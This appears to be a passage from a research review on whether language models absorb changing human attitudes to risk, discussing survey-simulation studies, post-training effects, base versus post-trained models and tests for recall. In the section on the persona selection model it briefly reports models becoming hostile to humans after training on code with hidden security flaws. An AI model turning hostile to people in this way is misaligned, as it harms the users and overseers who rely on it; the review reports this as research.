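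This kind of error is common. For *ChronoCulture*, Saha, Khurana and colleagues (2026) collected 408 questions that the World Values Survey and the International Social Survey Programme had repeated with the same answer scale. For each question and country, they paired the oldest available survey with the newest, which gave 10,360 pairs from 72 countries, covering 1985 to 2022. They then asked six models, including GPT-5.4 and Llama-3.3-70B, to estimate the distribution of answers in the country for each survey year, and also with no year given.

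A model might fail this test because it has little information about a country, even if its answers can change with the date. Saha and colleagues therefore left out the quarter of cases in which a model's answer, when no year was given, was furthest from every available survey. They treated human attitudes as stable if they shifted by up to 0.03, because sampling error alone can produce a shift of that size. They called shifts between 0.03 and 0.10 moderate, those of at least 0.10 strong and those of at least 0.20 very strong.

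When people's answers had shifted by more than 0.03 between two surveys, a model's answers for both years were closer to the same survey in 80% to 87% of pairs, depending on the model. Each answer was closer to its own year's survey in only 9% to 15% of pairs. When both answers were closer to the same survey, it was the older one almost as often as the newer one, so the models were not simply giving present-day answers for both years.

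The models were also less accurate when people's answers had changed more. GPT-5.4, the best of the six, came within 0.10 of the survey in both years for 80% of stable pairs, 37% of strong shifts and 20% of very strong ones. For moderate shifts, using the model's undated answer for both years would have been slightly more accurate than using its dated answers. An undated answer cannot be accurate for both years of a very strong shift, because no single answer can be less than 0.10 from two survey results that are at least 0.20 apart. The models' dated answers were accurate for both years in 10% to 20% of these pairs, so they contained some information about the largest changes.

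The models got the direction of large changes right more often than the size. Even when people's answers had shifted very strongly, the models gave identical answers for the two years in 10% to 33% of pairs. When the models' answers differed, they typically changed by 26% to 40% as much as people's, with a median cosine similarity, which measures agreement in direction, of 0.84 to 0.92. For moderate shifts, the median similarity was only 0.21 to 0.50. The models' changes were typically closer in size to people's for these shifts, at 60% to 95%, but this measure counts movement in any direction. The models also moved their answers by more than 0.03 in about a third of the pairs in which people's answers had hardly changed.

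In its answers about the importance of religion, Llama-3.3-70B underestimated the change in the United States, wrongly predicted no change in Australia, predicted a change in the wrong direction in India and exaggerated the change in South Korea.

The models' success also depended heavily on the topic. For strong and very strong shifts, their answers moved in the right direction in 94% of pairs about family life, but in only about half of those about democracy, social inequality or work, which is no better than chance. Attitudes to family life have become more liberal in many countries, and people have written a great deal about it. A model that had learned this general trend could therefore get many of the answers right without knowing anything about a particular country. If so, a model might do equally well on risk where people became more cautious, but fail where they became bolder.

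Including the year in the prompt barely helped on average. Compared with the undated answer, it reduced the error in 20% to 44% of cases and increased it about as often. It helped most when the prompt named the older year and people's answers had since shifted by at least 0.20. Even then, it reduced the average error by only 0.03 to 0.05.

Comparing only the most common answers would miss much of the change in people's answers. In Bangladesh, the share of people calling army rule "very bad" fell from 70% in 1996 to 39% in 2018, but it remained the most common answer. The most common answer also stayed the same in 68% of the pairs in which people's answers had shifted. The same problem could affect studies of risk, because a country may become much more cautious while most people still choose the middle of the scale.

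### Timing and reversals

A remembered trend can match the overall direction of a change and, by luck, its size. The table gives an invented example, showing the share of people who avoid financial risk.

| | 1990 | 2000 | 2010 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 30% | 30% | 45% | 40% |
| Model with a remembered trend | 30% | 33% | 37% | 40% |

The model reproduces the 10-point rise in caution between 1990 and 2020 but gets the timing wrong, which an investigator who compared only those two years would miss. Its simulated people become more cautious at an even rate over the thirty years, whereas real people's caution jumped after 2000 and fell after 2010. To reproduce the jump and the fall, the model would need information about those particular years.

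Daryani, Bogen and Daepp (2026), in *Accurate in space, unreliable in time*, tested both timing and reversals. They used World Values Survey results from 40 countries between about 1999 and 2023, with three or four surveys per country. They asked four models (Gemini 3.6 Flash, GPT-5.5, Qwen3.6-Plus and Claude Opus 4.8) ten questions on topics such as religion, national pride and what children should learn at home. They repeated each question ten times and averaged the estimates.

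The answers place each country on a map with two dimensions, one running from traditional to secular values and the other from a concern with survival to a concern with self-expression. Countries are 0.40 units from the centre of this map on average. When the prompt named a country but no year, the models' answers placed it 0.15 to 0.24 units from its position in the latest survey, compared with 0.49 to 0.62 units when the prompt named no country. The models' answers clearly reflected some of the differences between countries.

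The models were less good at keeping up to date. For each of the 36 countries whose values had changed appreciably, Daryani and colleagues found the survey closest to each model's answer when the prompt gave no year. On average, the survey closest to Claude's answer was 7.0 years older than the country's latest survey. The gap was 6.0 years for GPT, 4.7 for Qwen and 4.5 for Gemini. Adding the year of the latest survey to the prompt hardly changed the models' accuracy.

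Part of this lag comes from how it is measured. A model's answer can be closest to an old survey but not to a future one, so any error can only add to the lag. With three or four surveys per country, picking one at random would give an average lag of about 1.2 surveys. The models' lags were between 0.67 and 0.97 surveys, and those of Claude and GPT were not clearly shorter than random picking would give. The evidence that models are out of date is therefore weaker than a lag of seven years suggests.

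In most countries, the simulated attitudes to risk changed in roughly the right direction, but by too little. In the ten countries with the clearest trends, the typical simulated change was 45% of the real one for Claude, 56% for Gemini, 58% for GPT and 68% for Qwen. All four models exaggerated the change in the four countries that had changed least, though four countries are too few to establish a pattern.

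Most of the 40 countries had moved towards secular values and self-expression, so a model could do well by moving every country that way. To check for this, Daryani and colleagues compared each step in a model's path with the country's real step over the same years, then repeated the comparison with the model's steps shuffled. If the model's path reflects when a country changed, its steps should match the real ones better in the correct order.

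Gemini's steps agreed better in the correct order, by 0.12 on the cosine scale, and this advantage held in every version of the test. Claude's advantage of 0.09 was barely distinguishable from zero. GPT had no reliable advantage across all 40 countries, but it had a small one in the 14 countries with four surveys. Qwen had no reliable advantage in any version. It had also moved countries furthest in the right direction, so it behaved much like a model with a remembered trend.

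The shuffling test can miss some knowledge because it compares only the directions of the steps, not their lengths. If a country moved steadily in one direction but much faster in some years than in others, even a model that reproduced this pattern perfectly would score no better with its steps in the right order than with them shuffled.

Reversals avoid this problem. Six countries had clearly reversed direction: India, Indonesia, Japan, Jordan, South Korea and Zimbabwe. Their turns were between 129° and 169°, where 0° means continuing in the same direction and 180° means going straight back. Daryani and colleagues counted a model as reproducing a reversal if it turned by at least 120° at the same survey and moved at least half as far as the country had on either side of the turn.

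The four models were each tested on six countries, and they reproduced the reversal in four of the 24 cases. Claude and GPT did so for Japan, GPT for Indonesia and Gemini for Jordan. In three other cases, the model's path turned sharply enough but moved too little. Claude's path for Zimbabwe, for example, turned by 150° at the right point but covered only 19% of the distance. None of Qwen's paths turned sharply. Steps in random directions would produce a turn of at least 120° a third of the time, or about eight times in 24, so the models' seven sharp turns are no more than chance would produce.

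Most of this evidence fits a mixture of static pictures and remembered trends. Gemini's timing is the main exception. Gemini may have learned about particular periods from text written at the time, or learned the World Values Survey's published results. The shuffling test cannot distinguish between the two.

### Are undated answers closest to the newest survey?

*On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, an earlier study, compared models' answers to 75 questions with three rounds of the World Values Survey (2005–2009, 2010–2014 and 2017–2022). GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 agreed most closely with the newest round, which appears to show that models reflect the most recent attitudes. But Saha and colleagues found that when the prompt didn't specify a year, answers were closest to the newest survey in only 46% to 48% of cases.

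These results are compatible, because one is an average and the other is a count. Suppose a model's answers to two questions are closer to an old survey by 0.02 each, and its answer to a third is closer to a new survey by 0.10. The new survey is then closer on average, even though it is closer for only one of the three questions. Daryani and colleagues found this pattern in a single study. Every model's answers fitted the latest survey best on average across countries, but the latest survey was the closest in only 36% of countries for Claude and 42% for GPT.

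The figure of 46% to 48% should also be compared with chance. Many questions had more than two surveys, so a model choosing at random would match the newest less than half the time. Saha and colleagues separated Llama's results by the number of surveys. The newest survey was the closest match in 55% of cases with two surveys, compared with 50% by chance, and in 36% of cases with three or more, compared with 31% by chance. Llama's results therefore leaned slightly towards recent attitudes.

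The choice of countries probably contributed to the difference too. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* tracked agreement over time only in countries whose opinions the models already matched well. If the researchers measured that match against the newest survey, as they did in the rest of their study, their selection favoured that survey.

They suggest two reasons for the closer match with recent opinion. People living today rate models' answers during post-training, and the growth of social media has made recent opinions more common in training text. Only the second reason involves a model learning about a change from text. A third possibility is that a model has one fixed set of opinions and some countries have moved towards it. Agreement would then improve with each later survey even if the model had not learned about the change.

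### Learning the dates from survey answers

Changes in opinion can be regular enough to predict. In *AI-Augmented Surveys*, Kim and Lee (2023) trained a system on the General Social Survey, which has asked Americans about their opinions and behaviour since 1972. The system used a small language model, Alpaca-7B, only to convert each question's wording into a set of numbers. It learned another set for each of the 68,846 respondents and one for each survey year, then combined all three to predict whether a person would agree.

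Kim and Lee tested the system by hiding every answer to a question in a particular year. The predicted share of people agreeing was within 3 percentage points of the real one in 51% of cases, and within 5 points in 74%. Predictions for years before the survey first asked a question were slightly less accurate. The survey asked one question about same-sex marriage only from 2006 to 2018, but the system's estimates for earlier years closely followed the rise in support that other organisations' polls showed from 1992 onwards.

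Scrambling the numbers for the survey years barely affected the predictions. Before scrambling, the system had an 85.7% chance of giving a higher score to a random person who agreed than to a random person who did not. Scrambling the numbers for years reduced this to 84.9%, while scrambling the numbers for respondents reduced it to 72.0%. The period may still have mattered, because each person took part in only one year, so the numbers learned from their other answers already reflected when they lived.

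The system learned from dated survey answers, so its success is not evidence that language models absorb social change from ordinary text. When Kim and Lee removed a question from every year, so that the system had to rely on the question's wording and people's other answers, only 17.5% of its estimates were within 5 points. A similar system could help fill gaps in a series of surveys about risk, but investigators should test other models only against years in which people actually answered the question. Otherwise, they would be comparing one model's estimates with another's.

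### A dated test of risk-taking

No published study appears to ask models about people's risk-taking in different years and compare the answers with surveys from those years. The studies by Saha and colleagues and by Daryani and colleagues cover values in general, and neither has a category for risk-taking.

A few studies come close to asking models about attitudes to risk in different years. In *Evaluating and Aligning Human Economic Risk Preferences in LLMs*, models playing invented investors chose between shares and government bonds using average returns from recessions, from other periods or from the whole of 2000 to 2023. This changed the information about the investments but not the year the investors lived in. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (2026) simulated answers to a question about financial risk and found them less cautious than people's, but did not compare different years.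 *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts in Security* (2026) compares models with surveys of cybersecurity staff from 2017 to 2025, but the questions are about matters such as tools and staffing.

The survey data needed for a proper test already exist. The European Social Survey asks people how much they resemble someone who "looks for adventures and likes to take risks", with six possible answers from "very much like me" to "not like me at all". The question is part of a set on human values that has been in every round since 2002, according to the European Social Survey's *The Human Values Scale* (2023). In the 2002 results published in ARK's *European Social Survey* tables, 24% of men and 17% of women chose one of the two answers at the "very much like me" end of the scale. The World Values Survey has a similar question about adventure and risk, which *EAVIT* (2025)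 reproduces.

The European question may be most useful for checking whether a model invents a change. In *Trends in Value Priorities Across Western Europe*, Mentus (2024) analysed more than 240,000 respondents in 12 countries and found no significant trend between 2002 and 2020 in stimulation, the group of values that includes adventure. A model that repeated a stereotype of growing caution would probably make simulated people in 2020 less adventurous than those in 2002, although real respondents were not, on average. Giving the same answer for both years would be correct, but it would not show that the model could reflect a real change.

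To test for a real change, the investigator needs another question. The US Survey of Consumer Finances asked the same households about financial risk in 2007 and 2009, before and after the worst of the financial crisis. The four answers range from taking substantial risks for substantial returns to "not willing to take any financial risks". *Same Person, Different Advice* (2026) examined 3,712 households in which the same person answered both times and found a correlation of only 0.47 between the two answers. Some of the difference reflects real change and some is noise, but the noise matters less here because it largely cancels out in a response distribution.

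For a longer series, the investigator could use the yearly Dutch surveys from 1993 to 2011 that Dohmen and colleagues studied. The investigator would ask a model to estimate the distribution of responses for each year, and then again with no year in the prompt. The next step would be to compare the model's changes with the survey's between successive years, not just between the first and last, and to repeat the comparison with the model's changes in a shuffled order. Splitting each year's respondents into two random halves would show how large a shift sampling error alone can produce.

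Prompts should specify an age as well as a year, because the Dutch population grew older over this period. They should also match the survey in other ways, such as whether the question covers one person's attitude or a couple's joint attitude, as the American question sometimes does. The words should also mean the same thing to people in every year and country. *Measurement invariance of human values across time and countries* tested this for the European values questions using 374,565 respondents from 2002 to 2024. The expected structure of values fitted the data overall, but this does not guarantee that the single question about adventure is comparable everywhere.

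The investigator should then repeat the test with simulated respondents, giving each one a birth year, an age and a survey year. Each respondent should answer the survey question and choose between lotteries. A model might correctly describe Americans as becoming more cautious between 2007 and 2009 but fail to reproduce that change in its simulated Americans, who might choose the same lotteries in both years.

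Real changes in risk attitudes may also be too small for current models to follow. Among the Italian bank customers whom Guiso and colleagues surveyed, the share choosing the most cautious of four answers rose by 27 percentage points during the crisis. That implies a shift in people's answers of at least 0.09, near the top of the range that Saha and colleagues call moderate. Shifts outside a crisis are probably smaller, and for moderate shifts the models often changed in the wrong direction. The test should therefore include the crisis years, when a model has the best chance of success.

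### Why failing the test does not disprove absorption

Suppose the share of people who avoid risk rose from 30% in 1985 to 45% in 2015. A model estimates 43% for 1985, 44% for 2015 and 44% when no year is given. Its answers changed by 1 point while people's changed by 15, so it failed to reproduce the shift. The undated answer may still reflect that shift. If most of the training text dates from after 2010, the model could have learned the newer attitudes and applied them to every year. If attitudes had stayed at their 1985 level, a model trained the same way might have answered 30%.

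The dated test measures whether a model can tell periods apart, whereas the absorption claim is about what caused its usual answers. A model could easily pass the test when the claim is false, or fail it when the claim is true. For example, many people who grew up with seat belts would feel unsafe without one but could not say how many drivers wore them in 1970. Their attitude comes from a changed norm, although they know little about the change.

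Daryani and colleagues point out that their results show only that naming a year does not make information about the past readily accessible, not that models lack it. Describing the period in more detail might work better, but the description could reveal to the model how people felt about risk.

Researchers should not use a model that fails the test to estimate how cautious people were in 1985, or treat the difference between its answers for two years as a measure of social change. To find out whether a changed norm caused the model's default answer, they would need to know how it would have answered if the change had never entered its training text, which they cannot learn by rewording the prompt.

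## Ruling out later training and recall of published studies

Simulated respondents can be cautious even if the model learned nothing about a social change. Developers may have added the caution in post-training, or the model may be repeating results from published studies. An investigator can check both without training a new model, although checking for the effect of post-training requires a model whose developer has also released the base version.

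### How rewarding careful answers could make simulated people cautious

Suppose a user asks an assistant whether to put their savings into a friend's restaurant. One draft reply encourages the user, and another lists what could go wrong and suggests keeping some money back. The people who rate replies for the developer will probably prefer the second. Even a rater who would happily invest may think a stranger should get a warning.

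Training then makes the preferred reply more likely by adjusting the internal numbers that produce all the model's output, so it also affects similar answers. After many comparisons like this about money, medicine and travel, the model may become more likely to choose a sure sum over a lottery, even if no rater saw a lottery. When a researcher prompts it to answer as a retired teacher, the simulated teacher may be more cautious too, although real teachers have not changed.

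In an idealised version of this training, the effect on a choice between two answers has a simple form:

odds after training = odds before training × e^(Δ/β)

Here Δ is how much higher raters score the first answer than the second, and β is how strongly the training holds the model to its original probabilities. Suppose a base model chooses the sure sum 60% of the time when simulating a woman and 40% of the time when simulating a man. If post-training triples the odds of the sure sum in both cases, the rates rise to 82% and 67%, and the gap shrinks from 20 percentage points to 15. If it multiplies the odds by 20, the rates rise to 97% and 93%, and the gap is only 4 points.

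Post-training can therefore hide a group difference that the base model had learned, even when it affects both groups the same way. The women's odds remain 2.25 times the men's throughout, so an investigator who compares groups to cancel out post-training should compare odds as well as percentages.

### Does ethical training reduce risk-taking?

The December 2025 version of *AI as Decision-Maker* tested this on five models, including GPT-4o and Mistral-7B. The researchers trained each model further on 178 questions with answers chosen to make an assistant harmless, helpful and honest. In one example, a user asks how to make a bomb and the assistant declines to help. The models then completed several risk tasks hundreds of times.

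Mistral changed the most. In one task, the model can bet any part of $10, with a 33% chance of winning two and a half times the bet and a 67% chance of losing it. Mistral's average bet fell from $5.65 to $1.05. When it had $100 to bet, the average fell from $58.75 to $0. Its rating of its own willingness to take risks fell from 6.28 to 4.05 out of 10. Across the five models, a 10% rise in scores on ethical questions was associated with a 2% to 8% fall in risk-taking.

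This is good evidence that training on subjects other than gambling can change how a model gambles. It is weaker evidence about how commercial assistants became cautious, because the models in the experiment had already been through post-training and the study measured the effect of adding more. GPT-4o already gave the ethical answer more than 90% of the time and barely changed, so the estimate depends heavily on the other four models.

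The effect also depended on what the training rewarded. A version of Mistral trained only to be helpful described itself as risk-averse in all 100 runs, yet it put more money into shares than before the training. Its average investment score rose from 5.84 to 6.92 out of 10, while the version trained on all three qualities scored 3.49.

Some of the change in that version may reflect damage to the model rather than greater caution. Its score on a sentiment-recognition test fell from 70% to 17%. In another task, it chose the second-safest of six gambles every time, and it bet nothing in the $10 task even when the prompt described it as risk-loving. A model that had learned to answer rigidly could produce the same results. Training another copy of Mistral on 178 questions unrelated to ethics would test whether any narrow training has this effect.

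The researchers also had the models read transcripts of companies' calls with investors and predict whether each company would increase its spending on assets such as buildings and equipment. On a scale from −1 to 1, Mistral's average prediction fell from 0.124 to 0.001 after the full ethical training. All five ethically trained models gave predictions near zero, whether the prompt cast them as outside investors or as the company's managers. This suggests a persona may not remove the effects of post-training. But the researchers also recorded a zero when a model answered that the transcript contained no relevant information, so some of these models may have declined more often to make a prediction.

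### Base models and their post-trained versions

*Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2025) compared two base models with their post-trained versions on a 13-question test from financial planning. A higher score means more willingness to take risks. In one question, the test-taker is on a television game show and chooses between $1,000 in cash, a 5% chance of $100,000 and two options in between. The table gives average scores with a neutral prompt, one encouraging caution and one encouraging boldness.

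| Model | Neutral | Cautious | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, base | 27.8 | 21.4 | 31.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained | 25.6 | 14.7 | 42.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 26.9 | 17.9 | 38.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, post-trained | 22.7 | 15.9 | 44.6 |

With a neutral prompt, the post-trained versions were slightly more cautious, but all four models stayed in the test's "average" category. Post-training had a much larger effect on how the models responded to instructions, widening the gap between the cautious and bold prompts from 10 points to 27 for Llama and from 20 to 29 for Qwen. A persona that mentions a risk attitude may therefore produce a more extreme simulated person after post-training.

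This seems to conflict with the result for the ethically trained Mistral, which bet nothing even when the prompt described it as risk-loving. The results probably differ because ordinary post-training includes many examples of following instructions, while Mistral's extra training consisted of only 178 examples about ethics.

Wang and colleagues also gave the models lotteries with randomly generated payoffs and probabilities, then looked for the economic formula that best predicted each model's choices. The best formula predicted 94% of the post-trained Llama's choices but only 70% of the base model's. For Qwen, the figures were 83% and 75%. The least predictable model, at 60%, was one that DeepSeek had trained for reasoning. Random guessing would be right about half the time. A value of *r* fitted to a base model's choices may therefore describe them badly. Investigators should first compare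 how often the base and post-trained versions take the riskier option, and compare *r* only if the formula fits both.

Post-training can also make models more risk-seeking. Wang and colleagues chose a target risk attitude, used it to pick the preferred option in many lotteries, and trained the models on those preferences. After training, Llama's base model picked the preferred option in 98% of new lotteries when the target was strongly risk-seeking and 92% when it was moderately cautious. In the DOSPERT questionnaire, training on lotteries changed answers about financial risks more than those about health, recreation or social life. The effect of post-training on a commercial model therefore depends on which answers its developer rewarded, and developers rarely publish these.

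### Does post-training make models less like people?

In a much larger comparison, post-trained models were slightly worse than base models at predicting what people did. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026), in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments, with 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people. For each response, they recorded the probability p that a model gave to what the person did, then scored the model by its average −ln p, so a lower score is better. The value of −ln p is 0.69 for a response given a probability of 50% and 1.39 for one given 25%.

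Base models did better than their post-trained versions in almost every comparison. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason. Researchers usually call even 0.2 a small effect. Post-trained models tend to be more certain of their answers, which would lower their scores because people's behaviour is noisy. This can explain at most part of the difference, because their most likely answers also matched people's less often, which greater certainty alone would not cause.

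These results do not show that post-training makes simulated people too cautious, because the experiments covered many kinds of behaviour, including recognising words and solving reasoning problems, and a model that was too bold would also score badly. Not all post-training makes models less like people. Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur, which Binz and other researchers had earlier trained on people's responses in 160 experiments. On tasks new to Centaur, it did better than the model it was built from by 0.28 standard deviations.

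Binz and colleagues also added facts about each participant to the prompt, such as age, gender, nationality and education. This changed prediction accuracy by at most 0.02 standard deviations. The effect was just as small for base models, so post-training is probably not the main reason that personas fail to predict individuals.

### The persona selection model

According to *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026), a base model learns to simulate a huge range of characters because it has to represent the people in a speech or a novel to predict the next words. In this account, post-training then selects and refines one of these characters, called the Assistant, whose replies users read.

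On this view, each training example is evidence about the Assistant's character. Training the model to give a certain reply makes the Assistant more like someone who would give it. Marks and colleagues describe models that became hostile to humans in general after training on code with hidden security flaws. Another model, trained to use archaic names for birds, stated that the United States had 38 states, as it did in the 1880s, apparently because the training had made the Assistant a person of the nineteenth century.

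This could explain why ethical training affects gambling. Someone who refuses dangerous requests and recommends seeing a doctor is probably careful, and careful people in books and on web pages tend to take the sure sum. Training the Assistant to respond in these ways would then also make it favor the sure sum.

If so, post-training and absorption are partly the same explanation. Suppose that doctors and financial advisers wrote more cautiously in 2020 than in 1970 because their professions' risk norms had changed. A developer who wanted a professional-sounding Assistant would get a more cautious one by training on the newer text than on the older text. Post-training would have selected the character, but its caution would come from the changed norms in the text. A researcher who compared the base model with its post-trained version would attribute all of that caution to post-training.

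There is some evidence that post-training builds on existing characters. Marks and colleagues report that researchers found a pattern of internal activity that distinguishes the Assistant from other characters, and that in base models the same pattern corresponds to helpful, professional people. But researchers may find patterns from the original training easier to interpret, which would make post-training seem to reuse more of them than it does. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour their account explains.

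The account also leaves open what happens when a researcher asks the Assistant to play someone else, such as a 70-year-old woman. The model might simulate her directly, as a base model would, or simulate a careful assistant pretending to be her. In the second case, her choices would probably show some of the Assistant's caution.

### Running the same questions on both versions

An investigator can measure the effect of post-training by giving a base model and its post-trained version the same risk questions. A base model may not answer a direct question, so the prompt should read like a transcript that it can continue. Binz and colleagues used an interview format, in which an interviewer asks for the participant's age and other details before the experiment begins. The investigator should give both versions the same transcript and record the probability of each option instead of sampling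 answers.

In the notation used earlier for the Sydney lotteries, the post-trained model's caution is h + a + b, where h is real people's caution, a is the absorbed change and b is the effect of post-training. The base model's caution is h + a, so subtracting it from the post-trained model's caution gives b. If b accounts for nearly all of a model's excess caution, absorption explains little of it. Post-training cannot be the main cause if the base model is already much more cautious than people.

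Nobody can yet do this for GPT-4o, because OpenAI has not released its base model. Binz and colleagues note that the largest recent Qwen models also lack public base versions. Researchers therefore have to use smaller open models, whose developers may have rewarded different answers than OpenAI did.

A base model may also have learned to imitate cautious assistants, because recent web pages contain many chatbot replies and some developers add stories about well-behaved AI systems before post-training. The difference between the base and post-trained versions would then understate how much caution comes from developers. Testing an older base model, trained before chatbots became popular, would help check this.

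The comparison also doesn't show where the base model's caution came from. The term *a* is whatever remains after removing the effect of post-training, and it could as easily be a stereotype, a memorized trend or recalled results as an absorbed norm.

### Why successive commercial models cannot replace this check

Comparing an older commercial model with a newer one that has had more safety training usually can't isolate the effect of that training, because the models also differ in training text, size and training cutoff, any of which could change their answers. Suppose the older model's base version is 0.2 more cautious than people and post-training adds 0.6, while the newer model's base version is 0.5 more cautious and post-training adds 0.3. Both finished models are 0.8 more cautious than people, so a researcher comparing only those would see no change, even though the newer base model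 is more cautious and its post-training adds less caution.

Binz and colleagues found that newer Qwen base models predicted people's behaviour better, but that instruction training worsened the predictions by a growing amount, from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Testing only the finished models could not have separated these two changes.

The choice of task can also reverse the result. *AI as Decision-Maker* describes GPT-4-Turbo as safer and more risk-averse than GPT-3.5. GPT-4-Turbo did rate itself as less willing to take risks, at 5.00 out of 10 against 7.63 for GPT-3.5-Turbo, but it bet more in the $10 betting task, an average of $4.87 against $3.86.

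### Changing familiar questions

If the base model is already cautious, it may be recalling published research. It could have learned a general finding, such as that women take fewer risks than men, or the answers to a particular test. To detect recall of a test, an investigator can change the questions so that the familiar answer is no longer right.

Holt and Laury's lottery task is a simple example. Each question offers a choice between a safer option, which pays $2.00 or $1.60, and a riskier one, which pays $3.85 or $0.10. The chance of the higher payoff is 10% in the first question and rises by 10 percentage points with each question. Suppose the investigator lowers $3.85 to $2.60 and changes nothing else. The table shows the question at which different respondents would switch to the riskier option.

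| Respondent | Original payoffs | $2.60 instead of $3.85 |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats the textbook answer | 5th | 5th |
| Chooses the higher average payoff | 5th | 8th |
| Has a cautious attitude (*r* = 0.5) | 7th | 9th |

With the original payoffs, the first two respondents look the same. The new payoff separates them and shows whether the third has a consistent attitude to risk. *AI as Decision-Maker* multiplied every payoff by ten or a hundred in several tasks, which is much less useful for this purpose because respondents with constant relative risk aversion would make the same choices as before, and so would a model that had memorised the answers.

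Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested moral judgements in a similar way. An earlier study had found a correlation of 0.95 between people's ratings of 464 actions and those of GPT-3.5. Schröder and colleagues changed the meaning of 30 of these actions by altering a few words, or even a single letter, and asked people and several models to rate both versions. The table shows how four of the ratings changed. Negative ratings mean an action was judged immoral, and positive ratings mean it was judged moral.

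| Original action and new version | People | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him; to shave him | −2.94 to 0.48 | −3.90 to −3.82 |
| Closing a lift door on an elderly neighbour; on an elderly mosquito | −2.36 to 1.22 | −3.47 to −3.28 |
| Paying debts before buying things for oneself; before buying food for one's children | 2.56 to −0.32 | 3.70 to 3.81 |
| Copying a classmate's exam answers; copying notes about the exam | −2.24 to −1.27 | −3.80 to −2.37 |

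In the first three cases, people's ratings changed but GPT-4o-mini's hardly did. Schröder and colleagues conclude that models respond more to how similar a text is to their training text than to what it means. In the last case, however, the model's rating changed even more than people's. Some of the new versions are so odd that a model might treat them as typing errors. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

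Centaur's answers also differed noticeably from people's in this test, although Binz and colleagues found that it predicted behaviour well in new tasks. Both results can be true, because a new task from an ordinary psychology experiment may still resemble the experiments Centaur was trained on, while a sentence about an elderly mosquito probably does not.

A model may pass such a test by calculating the average payoffs, as reasoning models often do, rather than because it has absorbed a norm. Changing the numbers also doesn't stop a model from using a general finding. If its training data included the finding that women take fewer risks than men, it can make simulated women more cautious in an unpublished lottery. This kind of recall is hard to distinguish from a stereotype, because a sentence in a research summary links women with caution in much the same way as a sentence in a novel.

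Models may also have learned from published studies of how models behave. Marks and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers trained a model on statements that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When prompted to respond as Pangolin, the model used German, although its training included no examples of this. Many papers now report that AI assistants are risk-averse, and training on them could make a later model's Assistant more cautious. This is speculation, but it is another reason to include an older base model in the comparison.

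### Experiments that the model cannot have read about

A model cannot recall the result of an experiment that nobody had published when its training text was collected. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict results of social science experiments*, used this fact to test GPT-4. They gathered 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. They had GPT-4 answer as a range of Americans in each condition, and used the difference in its average answers between conditions to predict each effect.

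The predictions correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as the combined forecasts of a group of people. An earlier version of the work, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models*, reported a correlation of 0.85. The correlation remained high for studies that had not been published or posted online before GPT-4's training cutoff, so recall of the results cannot explain most of the model's success.

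But GPT-4 consistently overestimated the size of the effects. Correlation does not measure this error, because predictions of 2, 4 and 6 correlate perfectly with real effects of 1, 2 and 3. A model could predict equally well which messages make people more cautious and still greatly exaggerate how much. In 15 other very large studies, which tested many treatments at once, the correlations were lower but still similar to those of expert forecasters.

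People who had not seen the results predicted them about as well as GPT-4 did, presumably from general ideas about what persuades or worries other people. GPT-4 may have used similar ideas, including stereotypes. For example, the stereotype that women are more cautious than men would be enough to predict an unpublished finding that women avoid a new gamble more than men do.

These experiments also measure differences between conditions at about the same date. GPT-4 may predict those differences just as accurately even if its simulated people are all too cautious by the same amount, or have the attitudes of 2005 instead of 2020. Testing for absorption would require unpublished data on how willing people were to take risks at different dates, preferably including a group that does not fit its stereotype. An old survey that nobody has analysed could provide such data and, unlike a new experiment,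 could cover years that the training text describes well.

### Changes after the training cutoff

Testing a model on surveys taken after its training cutoff is another way to rule out recall. If the model matches earlier surveys much better than later ones, it may have learned the attitudes from text or from the published results. If it matches both equally well, its answers to the later surveys must come from something other than recall of their results.

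Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, ran a test of this kind with an annual survey of cybersecurity staff. They used the results from 2017 to 2025, except 2020, for which they found no survey. They asked seven models, none of which could search the web, to estimate the distribution of answers in each year, and repeated every request ten times. They included GPT-3.5-turbo because its training text ends in 2021.

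The models matched the surveys poorly in every year. They matched surveys from before their training cutoffs no better than later ones, and their answers did not follow the changes in the staff's answers. Each model gave much the same answers each time, so random variation does not explain the poor match.

The results give no sign that the models had memorised the surveys, since memorisation should have made their answers more accurate for the earlier years. But the results tell us little about absorption, because a model that was already inaccurate before its cutoff has little accuracy to lose afterwards. The questions also covered specialised subjects, such as tools and staffing, that the models may have read little about. A cutoff test works best on a subject where the model is accurate for the years before its cutoff.

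A similar test of attitudes to risk should compare the model's answer with two simple guesses, one that nothing changed after the last survey before the training cutoff and one that the earlier trend continued. In an invented example, 30% of people avoid financial risk in 2016 and 35% in 2020, and the model's training text ends in 2021. The two guesses for 2024 are then 35% and 40%.

If the 2024 survey finds 40% and the model also estimates 40%, the model could have continued the trend. A survey result of 33% would be more informative because it would mean the trend had reversed. If the model still estimated 40%, it would probably be extending a trend from its training data. An estimate of 35% might reflect the attitudes of 2020, though a fixed stereotype could produce the same number. An estimate of 33% might be luck, or it might come from later information, because developers sometimes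 use newer material in post-training than in the original training text. Testing the base version as well would help check for later information.

Attitudes also change slowly, so a survey taken a few months after a model's cutoff will usually differ little from the previous one, unless there has been a crisis in between. Researchers may therefore have to use a model that is several years old, and newer models might not behave the same way.

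## Training models on text from different periods

The most direct way to test the absorption claim is to train one model on text from before people's attitudes changed and another on text from afterwards, keep everything else the same, and ask both the same questions. If models absorb attitudes to risk from their training text, the two models' answers should differ on the risks where people's attitudes changed, and much less on other risks.

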